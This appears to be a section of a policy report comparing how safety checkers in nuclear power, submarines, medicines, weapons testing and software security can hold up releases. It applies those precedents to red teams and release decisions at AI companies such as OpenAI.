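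Criterion I of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* requires the people who check the work to have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Whoever is responsible for quality at a site must also have direct access to the managers they need to do the job.

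Criterion I lets a plant's owner arrange its checkers however it likes and hire contractors to do the checking, but the owner remains responsible for the result. Another criterion lets engineers check a design made by their own organisation, as long as they didn't produce it themselves. Heron's red team could meet that rule while sitting one floor above the product team. It would fail Criterion I if it answered only to an executive whose bonus depended on launching by 20 April.

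The checkers' power to stop work comes mostly from hold points, since Criterion I does not give them a general veto. A hold point is a stage that work may not pass without the consent of the owner's designated representative. Suppose welders finish a joint that another crew will bury in concrete. If the plant's documents include a hold point before the concrete, the crew has to wait for the inspection. Without one, the crew may cover the weld before the inspector arrives, and the inspector can then only object to work that is no longer visible. Appendix B also requires the owner to control defective parts so that nobody installs them by mistake, and to keep inspection records that identify the inspector, the result and any action taken.

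Senior managers can disagree with their quality staff, but they cannot exempt the company from the requirements of its licence. The NRC can fine an owner or order work to stop, and federal regulations also provide for criminal penalties. In November 1982 the NRC halted safety-related construction at the nearly finished Zimmer plant in Ohio because of quality assurance failures. The owners eventually converted the plant to burn coal.

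In July 2026 the NRC announced a proposed overhaul of reactor licensing that includes Appendix T, a lighter, voluntary alternative to Appendix B (NRC, 2026). The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, explain in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that an applicant could use Appendix T only to repeat an earlier plant with no change to the safety equipment. The committee judged Appendix T an adequate replacement for such plants and suggested that the NRC consider allowing it for new designs too, but warned that the overhaul's broad and rapid changes could contradict one another.

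The same package, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would drop a requirement that every part of a plant's emergency programme be reviewed by people with no direct responsibility for it. The NRC considers these reviews redundant because its own inspectors now check the same things. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to put a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

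Checking a repeat plant less heavily makes sense if nothing important has changed, because what engineers learned from the first one still applies. This is a poor argument for checking a new AI model less heavily, because the model would rarely meet that condition. Even a retrained version of the same model can behave differently in ways its developers didn't intend.

### Submarines

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. In 2003, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was then in charge of the Navy's technical requirements for submarine safety, gave Congress the likely explanation (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on the understanding that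 it would not delay the vessel. The test found 14% of them substandard, which suggests the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. Investigators believe at least one gave way and flooded the engine room.

The shipyard therefore had evidence of the danger before Thresher sailed, but the terms of the inspection gave the schedule priority. Within two months of the sinking, the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and resurface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

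SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices at the Navy's engineering headquarters. The programme manager manages cost, schedule and performance, much as a product manager does. The technical authority is responsible for the safety requirements, and named experts within it decide whether to allow an exception. The Columbia board later proposed a similar authority for NASA. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits compliance.

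Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents its records to a senior certifying official. The other two offices must attend and agree, and any participant can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. They repeat the review after sea trials, before the submarine may operate without restrictions. For a new submarine, the certifying official is the executive in charge of submarine programmes. The equivalent at an AI company would be a launch executive who signs the release but needs other offices to agree first.

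The separation is not complete, because the safety office and the technical authority's representative at these meetings both belong to the directorate whose head certifies overhauled submarines. But if a part falls short of a requirement, the programme manager cannot accept it without a waiver from the technical authority.

Certification also depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and pressure-test results, signed by whoever did the work. If a record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, however good it was. An inspector who finds a weld record missing doesn't have to show that the weld is bad, whereas the Thiokol engineers had to prove before the Challenger launch that the booster would fail.

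The same discipline applies to later repairs. Anyone who opens up a system covered by SUBSAFE has to document the work and sign for restoring it.

SUBSAFE's loss record is impressive but needs careful interpretation. Sullivan counts 16 submarines lost to non-combat causes from 1915 to 1963, about one every three years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 more over the next 40 years, but it lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan says the evidence points to causes the programme would not have addressed.

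That comparison makes the programme look more effective than it was, because only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War: one from a fire, one from a collision, and Thresher. At the post-war rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines in those 40 years. It lost one, which is still far fewer and probably not due to luck. But SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent fires or collisions, so better equipment and seamanship must explain part of the improvement.

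We can learn even less from the record about the independent safety office, which the Navy created only in 1985. No certified submarine had sunk in the 22 years before that. The Navy set up the office because it feared that discipline was slipping, and the office's audits and a review by senior engineers confirmed that it was. They found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, but the Navy found the problem without first losing a certified submarine, which is the best evidence here that independent auditors were useful.

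### Medicines

American drug makers must have a quality control unit with the power to reject their products. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, part-finished materials and finished drugs. The unit also approves procedures and specifications that affect quality, and approves or rejects products that another company makes under contract. If production records contain an error, the unit must make sure that someone has fully investigated it.

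The medicines rule grants the quality unit a veto but doesn't specify whom the unit reports to. Appendix B, the nuclear rule, has detailed requirements for the checkers' independence and little about a veto. A drug company could therefore give its quality head complete authority over every batch while letting the head of production set that person's bonus.

The law on selling drugs is the main thing that stops the head of production from ignoring a rejection. American law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker broke the manufacturing rules, even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself, and shipping adulterated drugs is a crime. Executives can be personally liable even if they didn't know about the violation. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1975, when it upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over a rat-infested company warehouse that he had told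 subordinates to clean up.

Companies sometimes bypass the quality unit. FDAnews reproduces an inspection finding about batch 5994 of a lidocaine cream. Someone outside the quality unit had approved the batch's manufacturing and quality records after reviewing them, and had also released the batch. The company's written procedures also left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. The finding doesn't suggest that the cream harmed anyone. Because the records showed who had approved the release, inspectors could object to it without showing that the cream was dangerous.

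The European Union relies more on an individual. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, its main law on medicines, a manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, who normally needs a relevant degree and at least two years' experience. The Qualified Person certifies in a register that each batch complies with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorisation. The company cannot lawfully sell a batch without this certification. A Qualified Person who neglects these duties can face disciplinary proceedings and suspension.

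The Qualified Person doesn't have to be independent of the company. The directive lets the holder of the manufacturing licence take the role if he is qualified. In a small firm, the person who certifies a batch might therefore also be the one with most to gain from selling it. Personal liability gives him a reason to be honest, but it doesn't remove this conflict of interest.

Regulators decide whether a new medicine is safe enough to sell, usually after years of clinical trials. The quality unit and the Qualified Person then check that each batch matches what the regulators approved. An AI company that cites drug makers as a precedent for its red team is comparing two rather different jobs.

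### Weapons

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Director oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions and whether they protect their users.

The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent. The Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and by law can give the Secretary an opinion without clearing it with anyone else. The Director must also approve plans for operational tests of major weapons before they begin.

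Under federal law, the Pentagon may first build a major weapon in small numbers, partly to have something to test. It may not decide to go to full-rate production until the defence committees in Congress have received the Director's report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

The law requires the Pentagon to wait for the Director's report, but not to follow its advice. If the Director concludes that a missile doesn't work, the Pentagon can still buy thousands of them, but it must first tell Congress, which can withhold the money. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, describes the Director's office as a counterweight to the armed services' own accounts of their programmes' progress.

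On 27 May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut any work that the law didn't require or that others already did. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office's civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and speed up the delivery of weapons. Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project, had at least partly triggered the cuts.

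A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. When the Pentagon halted a support contract, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. By January 2026, the number of civilian positions had partly recovered, to 45.

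The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. The staff cuts don't explain the whole decline, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office had stopped overseeing tests of the Army's new rifle. Congress had created the office partly because of rifle failures.

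Weapons can also avoid scrutiny through the Pentagon's streamlined process for getting new equipment to troops. The office's staff worried that the armed services might use it to escape testing. In 2024 the office received $10.6 million to watch programmes using this process more closely. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Warren's office (2026) published.

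Congress responded in its defence act for 2026 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. In their letter, the members argued that the Pentagon was not complying, and objected that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. In August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was abandoning the public reports.

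The cuts show how a check can weaken while its legal powers stay the same. The Director could still report directly to the Secretary, and full-rate production still had to wait for the Director's report, but the Secretary controlled how many people were available to write it. The evidence does not show that a defective weapon has reached combat because of the cuts. GAO's warning rests largely on interviews with the remaining staff, who have reasons to defend their office, and a flaw that nobody tested for could take years to appear.

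### The four designs side by side

| | Nuclear plants | Submarines | Medicines | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Quality assurance staff | Technical authority and safety office | Quality unit (US) or Qualified Person (EU) | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| To whom they answer | Managers senior enough to protect them from cost and schedule | Navy engineering headquarters, separately from the programme manager | Their company, under rules that a regulator enforces | Secretary of Defense and Congress |
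| What they can stop | Work at a hold point | Certification for sea trials or unrestricted operation | Any batch | Full-rate production, until they report |
| Who can override them | Senior managers, within the terms of the licence | Only the technical authority can waive a requirement | Nobody else in the company | The Pentagon's leaders, once Congress has the report |
| What happens if others ignore them | The NRC can fine the owner or halt work | The submarine lacks the certification it needs to operate | Selling the batch is illegal | Congress can object or withhold money |

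### Why managers comply

A plant owner or drug maker that overrules its own checkers risks losing the licence it needs to do business, so even a manager who cares only about profit has a reason to wait for the inspector. The checkers don't need to be especially brave or popular, because a regulator can penalise the company for ignoring them.

Mandatory records make that threat credible. An inspector who visits a factory two years later can still find out who released batch 5994. Signatures also make it harder to spread the blame. The Navy's technical experts are accountable by name for the exceptions they approve, and a Qualified Person's name goes in the register beside every batch.

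An outside regulator isn't always necessary, since the Navy runs SUBSAFE itself. But the Navy has an unusual advantage. Sullivan told Congress that submarine designers and senior managers, including those from the contractors, are routinely aboard during sea trials. They would therefore bear far more of the harm from a bad decision than the product head in the earlier cost example.

The Pentagon's testing office has the most senior reporting line of the four, but it depends on Congress to defend it. The Pentagon doesn't buy weapons under a licence that a regulator could suspend. The department that wants the weapon also pays for the tests, and a similar funding arrangement was the main weakness of NASA's safety office before the Columbia accident.

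### Would these rules work for AI?

These industries' products are fairly safe, but their safety records don't show how much the checkers' independence contributed, so the records alone are a weak reason for AI companies to copy these industries. Nuclear plants also have trained operators, backup systems and government inspectors, and medicines go through clinical trials before a factory's quality unit approves a batch for sale. These other safeguards were either already there or changed at the same time as the checkers' independence. The Gujarat trial is better evidence of the effect of independence, even though pollution audits are less like AI testing than reactor inspections are.

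The precedents are better evidence that a company can operate with a veto. Drug makers routinely release batches even though a quality unit could reject any of them. Nuclear power is a less reassuring example, since the NRC's own chairman complains of "unnecessary conservatism" in its rules. But that complaint is about the whole regulatory system, not specifically about quality staff who can hold up work.

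AI companies also release products much faster. A two-week hold adds less than 1% to the schedule of a submarine that takes six years to build. Heron had seven weeks between the end of training and its launch, so the same hold would add 29% to that period, and a rival might launch in the meantime. Speed alone doesn't rule out a veto. A factory can check a batch of tablets quickly because the regulators and the company spent years agreeing on what the tablets should contain.

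Nobody has an equivalent specification for a language model, so the head of a red team would have to defend many of her objections as judgements, which a product manager can dispute more easily than a failed pressure test.

A company could reduce this problem by copying SUBSAFE's narrow scope and giving the red team a veto only over a few severe dangers, such as useful help with making a nerve agent. The product team would handle rude answers and minor factual errors. Even without a precise pass mark, the company could require evidence before release of which version the testers attacked, how many attempts they made, what access they had, and who signed the results. If the testers had attacked an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic's did for Claude Mythos Preview, a rule like the Navy's would require someone outside the product chain to approve the substitution and record the reasons.

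Weapons testing is the closest of the four to red teaming. The Director's staff test a new system each time against the kind of opposition it might meet, and must judge whether it works well enough. They have less power to stop a product than submarine inspectors or a drug maker's quality unit. An AI company that copied their arrangement would guarantee its red team a hearing before every launch, but the chief executive could still cut the team from twenty people to five. To prevent that, the company would have to set a minimum budget for staff and computing time, and let someone other than the chief executive enforce it.

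## What does software security practice show?

Software companies rarely need a licence to sell their products, so a security engineer who objects to a launch usually has no regulator to back her up. Even so, some companies have built formal security checks into their release process. Microsoft's checks, which are among the best documented, let security staff hold up a release but left the final decision to executives.

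### Microsoft's Final Security Review

In 2001 the computer worms Code Red and Nimda attacked Microsoft's products, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, announced the Trustworthy Computing initiative in an email to all employees. He wrote that when choosing between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register, which published the email, suspected a "PR smokescreen" and pointed out that Gates's example of good work, a change to Outlook, had followed years of public humiliation.

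Microsoft then had whole product teams set aside time for security training, code reviews and testing. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, recall that this significantly affected schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management. Microsoft added the Final Security Review in late 2002 and early 2003, shortly before it released Windows Server 2003, and the review significantly affected that product's default settings. It became the last check in the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks that Microsoft made compulsory for most of its software in 2004.

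At Microsoft, each product team worked with an adviser from a central security team, starting at the planning stage. In its guide for other companies, Microsoft (2010) specified that the adviser must come from outside the project team and be free to report the team's rule violations without its interference.

Microsoft's *Phase 5*, an account of the release stage, lists what the adviser examined in the final review, including the team's analysis of how attackers might strike, the results of automated security tools, any security flaws the team had decided not to fix, and any requests for exceptions. According to Lipner and Howard, reviewers also rechecked bugs first logged as security problems and later reclassified as harmless. A similar check would have been useful in the dispute over Heron's email leak.

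For major releases, the central team also attacked the software, sometimes with help from outside contractors. Lipner and Howard thought this was a poor way to find and fix flaws. In their view, if the attackers found many flaws, the product team had done its earlier work badly and should go back to it rather than just repair those flaws. A leader of Microsoft's AI Red Team similarly described her team to Microsoft Research as an "indicator light" for product developers.

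The review could end in three ways. If the team had fixed every problem, the adviser certified the product. If some problems remained but the adviser and the team agreed on a compromise, the product passed with exceptions, which the team had to log and correct in the next release. If they could not agree, the adviser could not approve the product and the team could not release it.

The team could then fix the problems or appeal by writing a joint report with the adviser on the risk and the business reasons for accepting it. The report usually went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for company-wide security. The adviser could therefore block a release, subject to an override, and a dispute normally reached at least one person outside the product chain. A team that shipped without approval or falsely claimed to be exempt failed the review automatically,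 and both the project's executives and the security executive were told.

A large gap in the rules let a team release a public test version before meeting the security requirements. This was tolerable when test versions went mainly to enthusiasts. An AI company with the same rule could offer a model to millions of people as a "preview" and postpone the security review indefinitely.

Early results were promising. In the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for its web server, about a component that was not installed by default. But Lipner and Howard cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions. Microsoft also introduced the review together with new training, tools and code checks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting an outsider withhold approval.

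### Why security teams got less than a veto

Microsoft never had enough security experts to check everything. Lipner (2010) recalls in *The Security Development Lifecycle* that the company once assigned three programme managers to review Windows. Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that working closely with individual teams went well but "simply wasn't scalable". Microsoft therefore kept the central security team small and left product teams responsible for their own security.

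An absolute veto is also hard to apply to software, because almost all software has flaws. Microsoft stated that no product could pass the final review with a known vulnerability, even one rated "low", but the same document allowed products to pass with exceptions. When a rule is too strict to follow, whoever grants the exceptions decides which products are released.

Security teams also struggle to show the benefit of delaying a release, while sales departments can usually estimate what a missed launch would cost. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Microsoft Research that boards naturally ask how much harm a security measure will prevent, and that security chiefs find this very hard to answer.

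Cloud computing then made a single final review less practical, because developers change an online service continually. According to Lipner, Microsoft began to set how often teams had to do some security tasks, and required the most critical ones in every development cycle, typically a few weeks. For its online services, Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes a list of tasks that a security manager and a privacy manager must both verify before a release. This sign-off is still required, but checking that a team has completed its tasks is narrower than judging whether the whole product is safe.

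### Risk acceptance

Many companies handle the remaining disagreements through risk acceptance. The security team describes the problem and recommends a solution, and a business owner who wants to go ahead anyway signs a statement accepting the risk.

Microsoft similarly requires engineers who cannot meet a security policy in time to request a temporary exception, according to its *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*. The request includes the reason, any short-term protections, a plan to fix the problem and an expiry date. More senior managers review requests that carry more severe risks.

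The expiry date matters because a risk that is small over a few months can become large if nobody fixes it. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of exploiting a flaw. A manager who accepts the risk for three months accepts about a 3% chance of an attack. If the company leaves the flaw in place for two years, the chance rises to about 21%. NASA's old shuttle waivers had the same weakness.

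The case for risk acceptance is that the owner can weigh the risk of launching against the benefits. A security engineer may know exactly how an attacker would get in but have little idea what customers would lose if the product came out a month late. The owner also controls the engineers who can fix the flaw, and having to sign for the risk discourages carelessness. Security staff keep more of the product team's goodwill because they aren't the ones who refuse the launch.

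The main problem is that the person who signs may bear little of the harm, like the product head in the earlier cost example, and may have changed jobs by the time it happens. Customers bear the rest, though they never agreed to the risk.

Schneier (2002), in *Essays*, argued that software companies would cut features and spend longer on security only if they were held liable for their products' vulnerabilities. This was too strong, since Microsoft was already starting to invest heavily in security without such a law, partly because worms had alarmed its customers. But customers' alarm is a weaker motive when they cannot easily switch suppliers or tell which products are safe.

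The European Union has moved some way towards Schneier's position. Its 2024 directive on product liability covers software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data without proving that the producer was negligent. Companies cannot claim under it, so it would not help a business whose confidential files Heron had leaked.

### Whom should the security chief answer to?

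Most large organisations have a chief information security officer, who leads the work of protecting their systems and data. Traditionally, this officer reports to the chief information officer, who runs the computer systems. This arrangement keeps the security officer close to the people who can fix problems. But chief information officers have to finish projects on time and keep systems running cheaply, so they have reason to play down a flaw that would disrupt this work.

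Reporting to the chief executive gives the security chief more authority over other departments, though the chief executive has less time to listen and may be just as keen to launch. A board can protect the security chief's job and budget but meets too rarely to supervise the work.

American rules differ on who should supervise an organization's security chief. Federal law has each agency's chief information officer appoint a senior security officer to carry out the information officer's security duties. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates the American banking regulators, advised in its *Information Security* booklet (2016) that banks' security officers report to the board or senior management, not to the managers of IT operations. New York's financial regulator lets each company decide who supervises its security chief but requires the chief to report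 to the board in writing at least once a year.

The available data are patchy. Splunk, which sells security software, found in *The CISO Report* (2025) that 82% of the security chiefs it surveyed reported to the chief executive, up from 47% in 2023. Companies don't usually reorganise that quickly, so part of the rise may come from differences in who answered. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2025) found that 27% of businesses had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, down from 38% in 2021. The British survey includes many small firms with no security chief, so the two results do not contradict each other.

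Neither survey shows whether any of these reporting lines prevents attacks. As with the banks' risk officers, companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to give their security chief a senior position. Job titles can also be misleading. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that 13 of 24 federal agencies had not fully defined what their security chief was responsible for.

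Under the traditional arrangement, a red team would report to the head of engineering. The team would have good access to the model, but the head of engineering would have to pass on bad news about her own department's work. The two reporting lines that internal auditors use would suit a red team better.

### What went wrong at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate, and the board published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

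The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped that year after a large cloud outage, and it hadn't finished building a system to replace them automatically. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

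The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had drifted from the principles in Gates's email, and its decisions pointed to a culture that gave too little priority to security investment and "rigorous risk management". For six months, it had also left on its website a mistaken account of how the hackers probably got the key.

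The review board also examined other large cloud companies and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. This comparison makes its criticism more convincing than hindsight alone would, because investigators who know the outcome can easily find mistakes.

The Final Security Review might not have prevented the intrusion, even with an absolute veto. When Microsoft stopped replacing its keys, it changed how it ran an existing service, which a check on new releases could easily miss. The decision also shows the weakness of risk acceptance, whether or not anybody signed a form. Another outage would have hurt Microsoft immediately, while much of the harm from a stolen key would fall on its customers, perhaps years later.

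The review board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors oversee security reforms themselves, and that the company consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements. The second recommendation resembles Google's error budget, which halts releases when a service fails too often, but it applies to a whole company.

Microsoft accepted the findings. In *Security above all else*, Bell (2024) announced that deputy security officers would work with the engineering teams, and that senior leaders would review progress weekly and the board quarterly. The deputies in product groups report directly to the chief information security officer, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft will base part of senior exec comp on security*. They are therefore close to the engineers but do not depend on them for promotion. Smith (2024) told Congress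 in *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had taken overall responsibility for security and had told employees to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority.

Congress had reason to ask whether anyone would listen to the deputies. On the day of the hearing, ProPublica reported that a former Microsoft employee said he had tried in vain to warn executives about a flaw. Hackers later exploited the flaw in the SolarWinds attack, which reached several government agencies. GeekWire reported that Smith pointed to the new deputies when asked about the account.

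Microsoft also changed how it paid its leaders. From July 2024, one-third of the "individual performance element" of each senior leader's bonus depended on cybersecurity. Security therefore decided less than a third of the whole bonus (10%, for example, if individual performance decided 30%). The rule covered 16 people, according to Government Technology's *Congress Probes Microsoft on Exchange Breach, Cyber Failures*. Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that Microsoft also be able to take bonuses back. This would strengthen the incentive, because a flaw may come to light long after the company has paid the bonus. The key used in the Exchange breach, for example, was seven years old.

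Nadella's pay shows how small such incentives can be. Microsoft disclosed in its 2024 proxy statement, an annual report to shareholders on pay and governance, that he had asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got, but his total pay still rose 63% to $79 million, mostly because of share awards.

In the same month as Bell's announcement, Microsoft unveiled Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of whatever is on a computer's screen. It had to revise the feature in June over security concerns. GeekWire asked why a company that put security first had gone ahead with Recall at all. The objections led to changes before the new computers went on sale, but much of the pressure came from outside critics.

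The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025, so the board as it existed then will not be checking on Microsoft's progress.

### Google's disclosure deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team set up in 2014, looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It has no power to stop anyone's release. It reports each flaw privately to the software's maker and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix it. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details. It extends the deadline by 14 days if a fix is nearly ready, and shortens it to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021 it has usually waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix.

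Most vendors meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline for fixing flaws. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) found that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws the team reported under that deadline between 2019 and 2021. Google fixed 53 of its 56 within 90 days, two in the 14-day grace period and one later. Microsoft fixed 61 of its 80 within 90 days, 15 in the grace period and four later. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

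These figures suggest that Google takes the deadline seriously when the flaws are in its own products. They don't show that Project Zero searches those products as hard as competitors' products. They also don't show how quickly makers would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline.

Publishing a flaw before there is a fix can also help attackers. In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix. Microsoft had asked Google to wait, and complained that customers would suffer because it refused. Google introduced the 14-day extension the following month.

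An AI company could not safely copy this policy for every finding, because publishing a method for getting nerve agent instructions out of a model could be disastrous. It could instead copy a practice that Project Zero began trying in 2025. The team now publicly names the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Heron's red team could similarly announce, without explaining the attack, that a critical finding had been open for 90 days. This would put some pressure on the launch executive, but only after customers had been using the model for weeks.

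### Threat-led tests in European finance

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, EU financial regulators can require banks, insurers and other financial firms to let a red team attack them. Regulators select the firms whose failure would matter most, and these must normally undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years.

In such a test, specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. Testers then use those attackers' methods on the systems the firm uses for its daily business. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders have to respond as they would to a real attack. Detailed rules adopted in 2025 require at least 12 weeks of active attack. Afterwards, the firm sends the regulator a summary of the findings and a plan to fix them.

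A firm may use its own employees as testers, but only under these conditions:

- The regulator must approve their use.
- The regulator must check that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test.
- The specialists who study the likely attackers must come from outside the firm.
- The firm must hire external testers for every third test.

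The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers every time.

These rules address several ways a manager can weaken a test without asking anyone to lie. The regulator has to validate the scope, the law sets a minimum length, and the findings go to someone outside the firm. The regulator can also compare the employees' results with those of the periodic external test, though making one test in three external is a much weaker check than the surprise re-measurements in Gujarat. Firms still choose and pay their external testers, the arrangement that worked so badly there.

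At the end of the process, the regulator certifies that the firm carried out the test properly, not that the firm is secure. The systems tested are already in use, so the test is not a release gate, and a bank can spend 12 weeks on it without delaying a product.

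## Who can stop a release at AI companies?

AI companies have more freedom than banks or drug makers to decide who can hold up a launch. Most of the leading ones have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists oversight and conditions for halting development among their shared features. But the policies differ on who can stop a release.

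These policies also concentrate on the worst dangers. OpenAI's main policy counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Heron's email leak would fall far below that threshold, so a company could follow such a policy fully and still let the product manager decide how to handle the leak. Suppose instead that Heron's red team had found that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

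### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's first policy, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to December 2023, set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one for each danger. Heron would reach High if it could help a novice make a known chemical weapon.

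At OpenAI, Heron would first go through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, would receive the results in a Capabilities Report. If the group wanted more evidence, it could ask for a "deep dive", which might include attacks by human experts. A separate Safeguards Report would describe the protections against misuse and how well they worked.

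The group could then recommend launching Heron, ask for more tests of the protections, or recommend stronger protections. Under the framework, it should aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, would receive the recommendation, make the final decision, and accept any remaining risk.

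The advisory group can therefore only advise. Under the framework, it cannot "filibuster", and Leadership can decide without it. Leadership also chooses the group's chair, who settles any decision the group needs to make. Members are appointed by Leadership for one-year terms, so a chief executive could decline to reappoint someone who seemed too cautious.

The framework constrains the chief executive in other ways. It forbids launching a model rated High until protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so releasing Heron with no protections would clearly break the company's policy. However, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether weak protections are sufficient. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though access to highly sensitive information is limited. This makes it harder to hide an override from them. For major launches,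 OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasons for releasing the model, but not the group's recommendation.

### Where OpenAI's testers sit

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that measured dangerous capabilities, research teams that worked on safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that monitored released models. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red teamers also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o before its launch, with access to versions from different stages of training.

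The reporting line has since become harder to follow. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team that month. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says that the team still exists and its leads report to the head of safety.

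Both accounts of the reporting line could be true if the head of safety now reports to the executive who runs research. The testers would then be in a similar position to the safety team in the earlier example, which reported to a head of research. Their independence would depend on what OpenAI rewards that executive for.

### OpenAI's board committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than the advisory group. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors who led it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.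 Altman was no longer listed as a member. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

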